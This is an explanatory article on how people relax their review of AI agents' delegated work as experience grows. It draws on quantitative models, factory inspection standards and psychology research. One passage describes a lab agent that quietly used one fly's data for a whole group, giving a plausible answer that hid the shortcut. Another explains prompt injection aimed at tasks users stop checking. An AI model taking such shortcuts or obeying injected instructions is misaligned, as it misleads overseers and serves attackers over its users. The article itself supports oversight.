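# How Users Change Which AI-Delegated Tasks They Review as They Gain Experience

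## What it means to sort delegated tasks by risk

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to edit files, run commands, query databases or send messages on a person's behalf. People who delegate work to agents read some results line by line, skim others and accept the rest unchecked. The level of checking a user gives a kind of task (full review, a skim or none) is its risk tier. Users may write their tiers down as rules or sort tasks by habit. Review means a person's examination of what the agent did or produced, so clicking "approve" without looking does not count.

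As users gain experience, they may move a kind of task from one tier to another. This is reclassification, whether the user edits a rule or only behaves differently. How much checking a task deserves depends on reliability and criticality. Reliability is how often the agent gets that kind of task right. Criticality is how bad an error would be and how hard to undo, regardless of how often errors happen. Someone who has watched an agent succeed at a task thirty times has some reason to check the next attempt less closely, but those successes are evidence about reliability and almost no evidence about criticality. For example, if an agent has edited a shop's refund rules correctly thirty times, a wrong refund would still cost the shop as much as before.

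### Where a person can check an agent's work

Most older tools carry out a procedure the user chooses, whereas an agent is given a goal, which a language model interprets, breaks into steps and executes through other software. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides how to do the job. They identify four points at which a person can step in: before handing the task over, when the agent has drawn up a plan, while it is working, and when it delivers the output.

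Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers most of these points as settings. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a session in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt, where the user allows or denies that action. In plan mode, the agent proposes changes and normally makes none until the user approves the plan. Other modes are forms of auto-approve, which skips most or all permission prompts. One lets the agent edit files in its working directory, for users who prefer to inspect the changes afterwards. In another, auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Users can also add standing rules that allow every action of a given kind, block it or require the user's approval for it, and a blocking rule applies in every mode.

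Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), five give users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Even when users can intervene, they may not. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and found that the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking before the work, through instructions and shared planning, or after it.

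Where a user checks an agent's work affects what she can learn from the check. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A user who reads only final results would have counted this run as a success, since her record of an agent's reliability can include only the errors she is able to notice.

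People sort tasks because reviewing an agent's steps takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words.

### Criticality and reliability

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists the characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. It separates criticality, meaning the task's importance and the severity of a failure, from uncertainty about whether the task will succeed. It also lists verifiability, which is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome, and reversibility. It classes deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Counting reversibility as part of criticality is convenient, since an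 error is worse if nobody can undo it.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an error on a task, and *L* the loss if the error gets through. If a check would have caught the error, the expected loss from skipping it is *p* × *L*. A run of successes lowers the user's estimate of *p* but doesn't change *L*. Two tasks with the same error rate of one in a hundred can belong in different tiers because their losses differ, and the error rate below which a check is no longer worth the effort varies from task to task.

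*L* usually changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's record. A tested backup lowers it. Growth raises it, because a faulty refund rule does more damage in a shop with ten thousand customers than in one with ten. Users also learn about *L* from failures in a way they can't from successes. For example, a developer whose site goes down for a day after a bad upgrade learns how much damage a bad upgrade can do.

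An agent's reliability depends on the kind of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that software projects merged 82.1% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to code) for documentation and 66.1% of those for new features. Across all task types, the rate ranged from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine chores. Acceptance is only a rough measure of correctness, and the paper notes that reviewers may hold documentation to a lower standard. Even so, an agent's good record on help pages is weak evidence that it can be trusted with payment code.

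### Trust and risk in the decision to delegate

The best-known framework for studying whether people consider criticality when they delegate predates current agents. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that the decision to delegate depends on a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the machine. They split risk into accountability for the outcome, the chance of failure, and the impact of a failure, which is close to criticality.

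They then collected 1,000 survey responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one of 100 tasks on these components and chose among four degrees of delegation, from no AI assistance to full automation. Half answered about doing the task themselves and half about asking an expert to do it. Most preferred to have a human lead with help from AI, and the average answer did not favor full automation for any of the 100 tasks.

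Trust best predicted the preferred degree of delegation. The correlation for trust in the machine's ability was 0.52 in the personal version of the survey and 0.59 in the expert version. No component of risk had a statistically significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the expert version, the correlation for impact was −0.11 before the correction.

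This does not establish that people ignore criticality. Respondents were less willing to let AI explain a diagnosis and treatment options to a cancer patient than to a flu patient (1.4 against 2.2 on the four-point scale), but they also trusted the machine less with the cancer patient, so the effects of severity and trust are hard to separate. Respondents were also surveyed only once, about imagined systems, and were asked how much they would delegate rather than how closely they would check the results. Still, the findings are a reason for concern, because if successes build trust and trust governs delegation, people may become less careful with critical tasks about as readily as with trivial ones.

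In an experiment reported in *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students carried out 16 tasks in a web application, and 50 of the students had an AI assistant available. Those students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per updating task, the opposite of what one would expect from cautious users, though differences among the types of operation were not statistically significant. About half of the variation in use was between individuals. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, since a careful person might use the assistant just as often for a deletion but take more care over it, which a count of messages would not show.

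### Five tasks over six months

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop delegates five kinds of work to a coding agent. By month six, she has not noticed an error in any of them.

| Task | If an error gets through | Completed by month six | Tier in month one | Tier in month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a help page | A confusing sentence, fixed in minutes | 60 | Skim | None |
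| Adding a reporting query | A wrong figure in an internal report | 40 | Full review | Skim |
| Upgrading a dependency (outside code the shop relies on) | A broken feature or a security hole, usually reversible | 30 | Full review | None, if automated tests pass |
| Changing refund logic | Money paid to the wrong people | 12 | Full review | Skim |
| Migrating the production database | Customer records lost, perhaps for good | 3 | Full review | Full review by rule, but she approves within seconds |

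Anyone comparing the two months from outside would see less checking. Four different changes can produce that picture, and they call for different responses.

A changed rule or setting is the easiest to find. The developer wrote a standing rule that lets the agent install upgrades whenever the tests pass, and that rule is in a dated file. But a setting can also change without the user deciding to change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) described a default that required approval for every file write and shell command. Current versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default. Users who had chosen another default keep it unless they agree to switch, but those who never chose one now start with far fewer approval prompts.

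A task can also stay in the tier marked for review after the user has stopped reading it. The database migration still triggers a permission prompt, but the developer, who spent twenty minutes on the script in month one, now clicks through. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly recalled worrying about permissions at first, but the requests were all alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy states. The paper suggests looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals, though quick approvals and few rejections could also mean that the agent has improved. A better test, which the paper also describes, is to insert proposals that are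 wrong, with the action itself blocked, and see whether reviewers catch them.

The share of delegated work a user reviews can change just because the mix of tasks changes, even if she treats each risk tier as before. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line of serious production code, while another is content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Suppose one person follows both policies, reviewing all production code and no prototypes. If she delegates ten production tasks and ten prototypes in month one, then ten production tasks and forty prototypes in month six, the share she reviews falls from half to a fifth.

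Finally, a user may stop approving each step and watch the agent, interrupting when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which experienced users fully auto-approved over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, while interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but not how closely they were watching the rest of the time.

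### Justified recalibration and drift

Reclassifying a task is justified recalibration when the evidence about both reliability and criticality supports it. Drift is reclassification that reduces review more than the evidence supports. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for cases where a whole group comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing has gone wrong. A user can drift even while judging the agent correctly. Tomašev and colleagues define trust calibration as matching trust to the true capabilities of whoever receives the task, and a user can do this exactly while forgetting how much harm a rare failure would do.

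Behavior alone seldom shows which of the two has occurred. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. Projects that had never seen the agent accepted 37% of its fixes, those that had merged one to four of its earlier pull requests accepted 51%, and those that had merged twenty or more accepted 70%. These rates are consistent with three explanations. The maintainers may have learned correctly that the agent was good, they may have stopped reviewing its fixes carefully, or projects that suit agents may have built up longer records with them.

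Written records would help to tell them apart. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, calls for each team to keep a register of what it delegates, the tier, the reason and past performance. The team then uses recorded error rates and missed errors to decide whether to move a task up or down a tier. The developer kept no such register, so her moves can be justified only by what she knew at the time.

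She was justified in no longer reviewing the help pages, because sixty clean results are decent evidence and a bad sentence there does little harm. Skimming the reporting queries is defensible if she still compares the total with a figure she already trusts, because a query that counts some orders twice runs without any warning and returns a plausible table.

Whether the dependency upgrades can safely be installed automatically depends less on the thirty successes than on the tests. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, though some added that this is only as reliable as the tests. A new version with a security flaw could pass every test the shop has. Automatic installation is therefore reasonable for the features the tests cover, but it leaves security unchecked.

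Skimming the refund logic looks like drift. Twelve successes are a short record for code that pays out money, and nothing in the example has reduced the harm an error could do. A cap on automatic refunds, or a trial release to a few customers, would have given her a better reason to skim. The database migration is the clearest example of drift, because it has only three successes behind it and the worst possible loss of the five tasks. She never decided to stop reviewing migrations, and her settings still send every one to her for approval.

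## What a run of successes can justify

The number of error-free results a user needs to see before she can stop reviewing a kind of task can vary widely, depending on how much effort a review takes and how much harm an error would do.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that reviewing a task costs *c*, counting the user's time as money, and that a review catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. Without a review, the expected loss is still *p* × *L*, the error rate times the loss from an error that gets through. With one, the user pays *c* and still bears the errors she misses, so the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Reviewing is cheaper when

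*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The break-even error rate is therefore *c* / (*d* × *L*). If the agent errs more often than that, reviewing is worthwhile on average. If an error takes a lot of work to repair even when someone catches it early, *L* should include only the loss that catching it avoids.

In 1986, W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality control, proposed a similar test for factories deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. As Baudin (2017) recounts, Deming set a threshold at which a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything. If every part is equally likely to be faulty, either all of them are worth inspecting or none are.

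Deming's test works only if *p* is steady. Papadakis, a quality engineer who applied the test to manufacturing cases, points out that it assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot measurements over time to show when a process has changed. It also assumes that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspectors. In several of the cases, the factory had to keep inspecting every item indefinitely.

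The developer at the online shop has nothing like a control chart, so she has to learn *p* from the reviews themselves. An early review is useful beyond the errors it catches because it also informs her decision about every later task of the same kind. When many such tasks lie ahead, she has reason to keep reviewing somewhat past the break-even point, and to review gradually less often instead of stopping all at once.

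By the same condition, clicking through approvals isn't worth even a few seconds if *d* is close to zero, however often the agent errs. Stopping would save that time and barely change the expected loss. The user needs a check that works, such as a trial run on a copy of the database, or a backup that reduces *L*.

### What a clean record shows about the error rate

The developer can estimate *c* and *L* directly, but she has to infer *p* from the agent's record. If each task carries the same independent chance of error, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with an error rate of 5% would produce sixty in a row only about 4.6% of the time, so sixty clean help pages make an error rate above 5% hard to believe. To generalize, one looks for the error rate at which a clean run would have just a 5% chance:

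(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a disastrous complication with a procedure. They gave the formula for *n* above 30. It overstates the bound for shorter runs, such as the twelve clean changes to the shop's refund logic, where it gives 25% and the exact calculation gives 22%.

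The bound is roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible given the record. For a best guess, the developer can use a Bayesian estimate, which updates a prior (her beliefs about *p* beforehand, expressed as a distribution) using the record. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean results, the probability density of *p* is then (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and its mean is 1/(*n* + 2). For sixty clean results, the mean is 1.6%, compared with a bound of 5%.

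Expected loss is proportional to *p*, so a user who cares only about average cost should compare the mean with the break-even rate. A user who wants to be fairly sure that the error rate is below break-even would use the bound, which requires about three times as many clean results. The table shows both calculations for two of the developer's five tasks, assuming that a review costs $5 and catches every error.

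| | Help page | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if an error gets through | $200 | $50,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| Clean results needed, by the bound | 120 | 30,000 |
| Clean results needed, by the mean | 38 | About 10,000 |
| Clean results so far | 60 | 3 |

Sixty clean help pages are more than enough to justify skipping the review if she uses the mean, but only half of what she needs if she uses the bound. They would be enough under the bound if a bad sentence cost $100 instead of $200. The choice between the two matters little, because even if the error rate really were 5%, skipping the review would leave her only $5 worse off per page on average.

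Her database migrations are far short of either threshold. She has done three in six months, and at that pace 10,000 would take more than 1,600 years. Five dollars is also too low an estimate of the cost of reading a migration script, since twenty minutes of a developer's time might cost $35. Using $35 would raise the break-even rate to 0.07% and lower the mean-based threshold to about 1,400 migrations, which would still take over two centuries.

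The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, puts more weight than the uniform prior on error rates near 0 and 100%. With it, the mean error rate after *n* clean results is 1/(2*n* + 2), so the help page needs 19 clean results instead of 38. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to represent ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends a prior that uses all the available information.

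For example, the developer might know that similar agents get about one help page in a hundred wrong. If she gives that knowledge the weight of a hundred earlier trials, her estimate starts at 1%, which is below the break-even rate, so she could skip the review from the first day. The same prior for migrations would lower the requirement only from about 10,000 clean results to 9,900. Background knowledge can replace a long record when errors do little harm, but it would have to be far stronger for a task like the migration.

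The same paper cautions that 95% bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If each step of a five-step job has had sixty clean trials, adding the five bounds gives an error rate of 25%, while adding the five mean estimates gives about 8%. The higher figure would be right only if all five steps were near their worst plausible rates at once. A user who relied on it might refuse to give the agent a job that a person does less reliably.

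### When a clean record misleads

These formulas assume that the user sees every failure and that the next task resembles those in the record, but neither assumption is safe with agents.

Suppose only a fraction *s* of failures ever comes to light. The chance of a spotless-looking record is then (1 − *s* × *p*)ⁿ, and the bound rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). If one failure in five comes to light, reaching the same bound takes five times as many trials, or 600 for the help pages and 150,000 for the migrations. For the sixty help pages already done, the bound becomes 25% and the Bayesian mean about 8%. Both are well above the break-even rate, so the developer should still be reviewing the help pages.

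Failures are most likely to stay hidden in tasks that nobody reviews. Once the developer stops reading help pages, she learns of a mistake only if someone complains, yet each page that draws no complaint feels like another success. Only the pages she reviewed properly should count in full toward *n*. An upgrade with a security flaw can also look fine until somebody exploits it, so thirty upgrades from last year that have caused no trouble are better evidence than thirty from last week.

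Suppose the developer's review catches only half of all errors. After 120 clean reviews, she can be fairly confident that another review has less than a 2.5% chance of catching an error, so it isn't worth $5. But the error rate could still be as high as 5%, so even though she may be right to drop this review, she can't conclude that the pages are correct.

Another mistake is to count successes on easy tasks as evidence about hard ones. The developer has 145 completed tasks across her five kinds of work and has noticed no errors. Pooling them gives a bound of about 2% on the error rate, but only three are migrations, and the bound for migrations alone is 63%. A weakness on hard tasks can easily go unnoticed in a mixed record. An agent that never failed at easy tasks but failed at 5% of hard ones would have a 60% chance of completing ninety easy tasks and ten hard ones without an error.

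Splitting the record also has a drawback, because a narrow category takes a long time to fill. A reasonable compromise is to pool tasks only when they can go wrong in the same ways. Two jobs rewording help pages can probably be pooled, but rewording a help page can't be pooled with rewriting the refund rules.

The formulas also treat *p* as fixed. A new model version, new tools or new instructions can change it, and the old record then describes a system the user no longer has. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, address a similar problem in ammunition production, where machines wear out and parts fail. They estimate the defect rate from past tests, but multiply the weight of all earlier results by 0.8 with each new lot (a batch of items made together). The weight shrinks even when nobody tests the new lot, so confidence falls if testing stops.

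Discounting old results limits how much evidence a record can contain. If a user discounted her earlier results by 1% with each new task, even an endless run of successes would be worth no more than 100 trials. Judged by the mean, that is enough to stop reviewing the help page, but it could never be enough for the migration. Starting again from zero after every update would often be too strict, because a new model may well be better overall, though it might not be better at refund logic.

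A run of successes is even weaker evidence when someone is trying to make the agent fail. Agents read emails, web pages and files written by other people, and an attacker can put instructions in them for the agent to follow, which security researchers call prompt injection. Handling a thousand ordinary emails correctly is little evidence that an agent will correctly handle an email written to make it fail, since it may never have encountered one. An attacker who knows which tasks the user no longer reviews can also target those tasks.

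### How factories relax inspection

Manufacturers have long had formal procedures for checking less as a good record builds up. In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a random sample from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the defects in the sample. Harold Dodge introduced skip-lot sampling in 1955 to reduce inspection when previous lots had been good (*Skip-Lot Sampling*, 1990).

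Boarnet and Powell describe a common version of skip-lot sampling, SkSP-2. Inspectors test every lot until a set number in a row have passed. They then test each new lot with a fixed probability and skip the rest. If a lot fails, they go back to testing every lot until the set number in a row have passed again. In one typical plan, inspectors skip nine lots in ten on average after six passes in a row.

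Because the selection is random, nobody can predict which lots will escape inspection, and the tested lots remain a fair sample of the others. However, inspectors take longer to detect problems under this plan. If every lot suddenly became bad enough to fail a test, an average of nine would get through before inspectors tested one.

Boarnet and Powell simulated the plan under several patterns of quality. When quality was steady and acceptable, it cut testing by 87% and let no bad lots through, because there were none. When quality was acceptable on average but varied unpredictably from lot to lot, the plan cut testing by 70%, and the share of bad lots accepted rose from 30% to 80%. (Testing every lot still missed some, since a bad lot can yield a good sample.)

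Boarnet and Powell's own method, which adjusts the chance of testing to the latest estimate of quality, also failed when quality varied unpredictably. Even at its stricter setting, it accepted 71% of bad lots. When quality followed a trend, it accepted 16.7% of bad lots, compared with 16.2% under full testing, and used 23% fewer tests. An agent's errors may be closer to the unpredictable pattern if they depend on the details of each request. Boarnet and Powell advise testing every lot when even a small increase in accepted bad lots could seriously harm the end user.

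Switching rules apply similar reasoning to the amount of inspection each lot receives. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a forerunner of the current international standard, starts every supplier at normal inspection and then applies these rules:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
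| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | At least ten lots in a row pass, total defects are low enough, production is steady, and reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
| Sampling stops until the supplier corrects the problem | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

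A supplier needs at least ten good lots to qualify for reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, has similar rules. In the edition in force until 2026, a supplier needed a "switching score" of at least 30 to qualify for reduced inspection and returned to normal inspection after one rejected lot, as SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows.

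The 2026 edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* adds skip-lot inspection to the switching rules. It applies to a series of lots from one producer using one process, and anyone with several producers or processes must apply it to each separately. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden, who chairs the American Society for Quality's standards committee, notes that "supplier" in the revised rules can mean an internal supplier that passes products from one process to another. An agent handing code to a developer is in a similar position.

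A separate skip-lot standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), is meant for suppliers that already have a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls, so a clean record alone is not enough. The standard also has procedures for interrupting the skipping, requalifying a product, and disqualifying a product or its supplier.

These systems treat critical defects separately. Under the 1989 military standard, inspectors apply the switching rules to each class of defect independently, so a good record on minor defects cannot lead to looser inspection for major ones. An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product unsafe or to prevent a major item, such as a ship or aircraft, from performing its function. It allows inspectors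 to check every unit for such defects and to reject the lot as soon as they find one. *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military product specification, requires inspectors to check every item for critical characteristics and to reject the lot if a single item fails.

The 1989 sampling plans are suitable only for acceptable defect rates of 0.01% or higher. The break-even rate for the database migration is exactly 0.01%, the lowest rate the plans cover.

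### What an informal version lacks

Like an inspector using skip-lot sampling, the developer reviewed almost everything at first and less after a run of successes. But she never decided how long the run had to be, and people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare failures too little weight. She also stopped reviewing help pages entirely, whereas a skip-lot inspector keeps testing a random share. If the agent became worse at help pages, she might find out late or not at all.

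She also has no rule for returning to full review. A factory goes back to normal inspection when production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed. The equivalent for her would be a new model version or an unfamiliar kind of request, but nothing in her routine makes her respond to either. She could also dismiss a failure as a one-off, whereas under the military standard one rejected lot ends reduced inspection, whatever the explanation. And she both reviews the work and wants it finished quickly, while in a factory the inspector and the supplier are usually different people.

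Her written plan for the help pages could be to review the first 38 in full, then a random one in ten, and return to reviewing all of them after any error or model update. Random sampling would cut her average review cost from $5 to 50 cents a page. She should plan to review every migration, because a single failure that she could have caught would cost as much as 10,000 reviews.

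## Older experiments and field studies on people and reliable machines

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and safety researchers studied how people monitor machines that rarely fail. Their work suggests three reasons why the developer at the online shop might review less after six months. She may now think errors are less likely. She may think errors are as likely as before but check less carefully because other work competes for her attention. Or she may approve by reflex because she has answered the same prompt so often that she no longer takes in its contents.

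A lower estimate can be justified recalibration if the record supports it. The other two reduce review without any judgment about the task.

### A lower estimate of the risk

People can learn the odds of a failure from a description, such as a published error rate, or from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two in 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities of two gambles and chose between them. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press drew an outcome from that gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

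One of the six problems resembles the decision whether to review. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or run a 10% risk of losing 32. The sure loss is like the effort of a review, and the gamble is like skipping it. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, though one was not statistically significant.

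Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and in so few draws a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies. In the problem with the sure loss, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

The same thing can happen to people who review an agent's work. Suppose an agent gets one dependency upgrade in a hundred wrong, and a hundred developers each review thirty upgrades. About 74 of them would see no errors. The other 26 would see at least one, an apparent error rate of 3.3% or more. Most developers' records would therefore understate the true rate of 1%, and the rest would overstate it. The underestimates would also last longer, because a developer with a clean record may stop reviewing and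 never learn that the agent makes errors, while one who has seen an error keeps reviewing and gradually learns that errors are rare.

Later work confirmed the gap but found it smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices from experience and from description differed by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, as reviewing a task roughly is, and in those choices it grew as the rare event became rarer. It was much smaller when both options were risky.

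Wulff and colleagues also found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people decided how long to sample, they chose before seeing every possible outcome. But the gap still averaged 14.8 points in experiments that reduced or removed the sampling error, so small samples were not the only cause.

Researchers disagree about whether people also misjudge the events they have seen. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the pattern reverses once they control for sampling biases. People also take into account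 how much evidence they have. In two laboratory studies and a review of earlier work, Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who decide from samples respond to how confident the sample allows them to be.

The most likely problem for a user who has not yet seen a failure is therefore that she assumes failures don't happen. The formulas in the previous section correct for this because they never set the error rate to zero. An error rate pooled from many users would also help if their tasks were similar to hers.

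The order of events may also matter. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This suggests that an early failure would lose influence as successes follow it. Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, and not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop when the latest draws favor one option, which would make those draws look decisive. A user who decides as she goes when to stop reviewing is likewise likely to stop after a good streak. Deciding the number of reviews beforehand might keep an early error from losing its influence, although the experiments involved lotteries, and fixing the number of draws did not remove the gap.

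### Near-misses that feel like successes

Some errors do no harm because of luck. Suppose an agent's migration script deletes a column of customer data that a shop happened to stop using the week before. Nothing breaks, so a user who tracks only outcomes will record another success, even though the error was serious and should raise the estimate of the agent's error rate.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people treat near-misses as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Managers who had avoided failure by luck were rated about as highly as successful ones, and both were rated higher than those who had failed. NASA was a relevant setting because it had lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia after earlier flights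 survived similar damage.

In further experiments, people who learned of near-misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. In one of them, Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups failure data but gave only one group a further paragraph about near-misses. The analysis suggests that the near-misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they would calculate. If so, a user could believe the agent fails as often as before and still feel comfortable skipping the review.

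Later studies found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how people with different levels of expertise made decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who interpreted a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

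*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) found a similar contrast with a hurricane threat. People who heard about an earlier near-miss that caused no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. A near-miss with vivid negative details did not have this effect. The harmless near-miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

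In all of these experiments, the researchers told people about the near-miss. A user of an agent can discover one only by examining what the agent did, which is how the biology laboratory described earlier found its agent's lucky shortcut.

### Less attention while other work competes

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually by someone who has come to rely on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they also had to notice when the routine failed.

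For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with variable automation. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was poor throughout, which suggests that consistent performance, as well as good performance, can make people complacent.

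In a second comparison, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They missed failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This is good evidence that attention matters, but it does not prove that their estimate of the risk stayed the same, because someone who expects few failures will still watch for them if she has nothing else to do.

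A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects both beginners and experts, that simple practice does not cure it, and that attention plays a central part. Experience with agents may therefore not protect a user from complacency. Users also delegate so that they can do other work, so they are normally busy with something else while the agent runs, which is the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

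### Looking for errors that are almost never there

Attention can also fail when a person's only task is to look. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

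The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a study of a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, describes how people search when targets are rare. They decide sooner that an image contains nothing, look at fewer objects in it, and become less willing to report a target. They raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer real targets. Their sense of how rare the targets are may be quite accurate, but it shortens the search even though they are still supposed to inspect every image.

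The probability *d* that the developer's review catches an error may therefore fall along with the error rate *p*. Suppose her agent gets 0.15% of database migrations wrong, at a loss of $50,000 each. If she caught 92% of the errors, a review would save $69 on average, well above its $35 cost. If she caught 27%, it would save about $20, less than it costs. The detection rates come from a game and may be quite different for code, but the example shows how a review can stop paying for itself because the reviewer no longer expects to find anything. She would then need a better check, as she does for approvals she clicks through.

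*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested whether people search harder for targets that matter more, by varying how often targets appeared and how much reward they carried. People found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Marking migrations as critical may therefore help the developer without fully making up for how rarely she finds problems in them.

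The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

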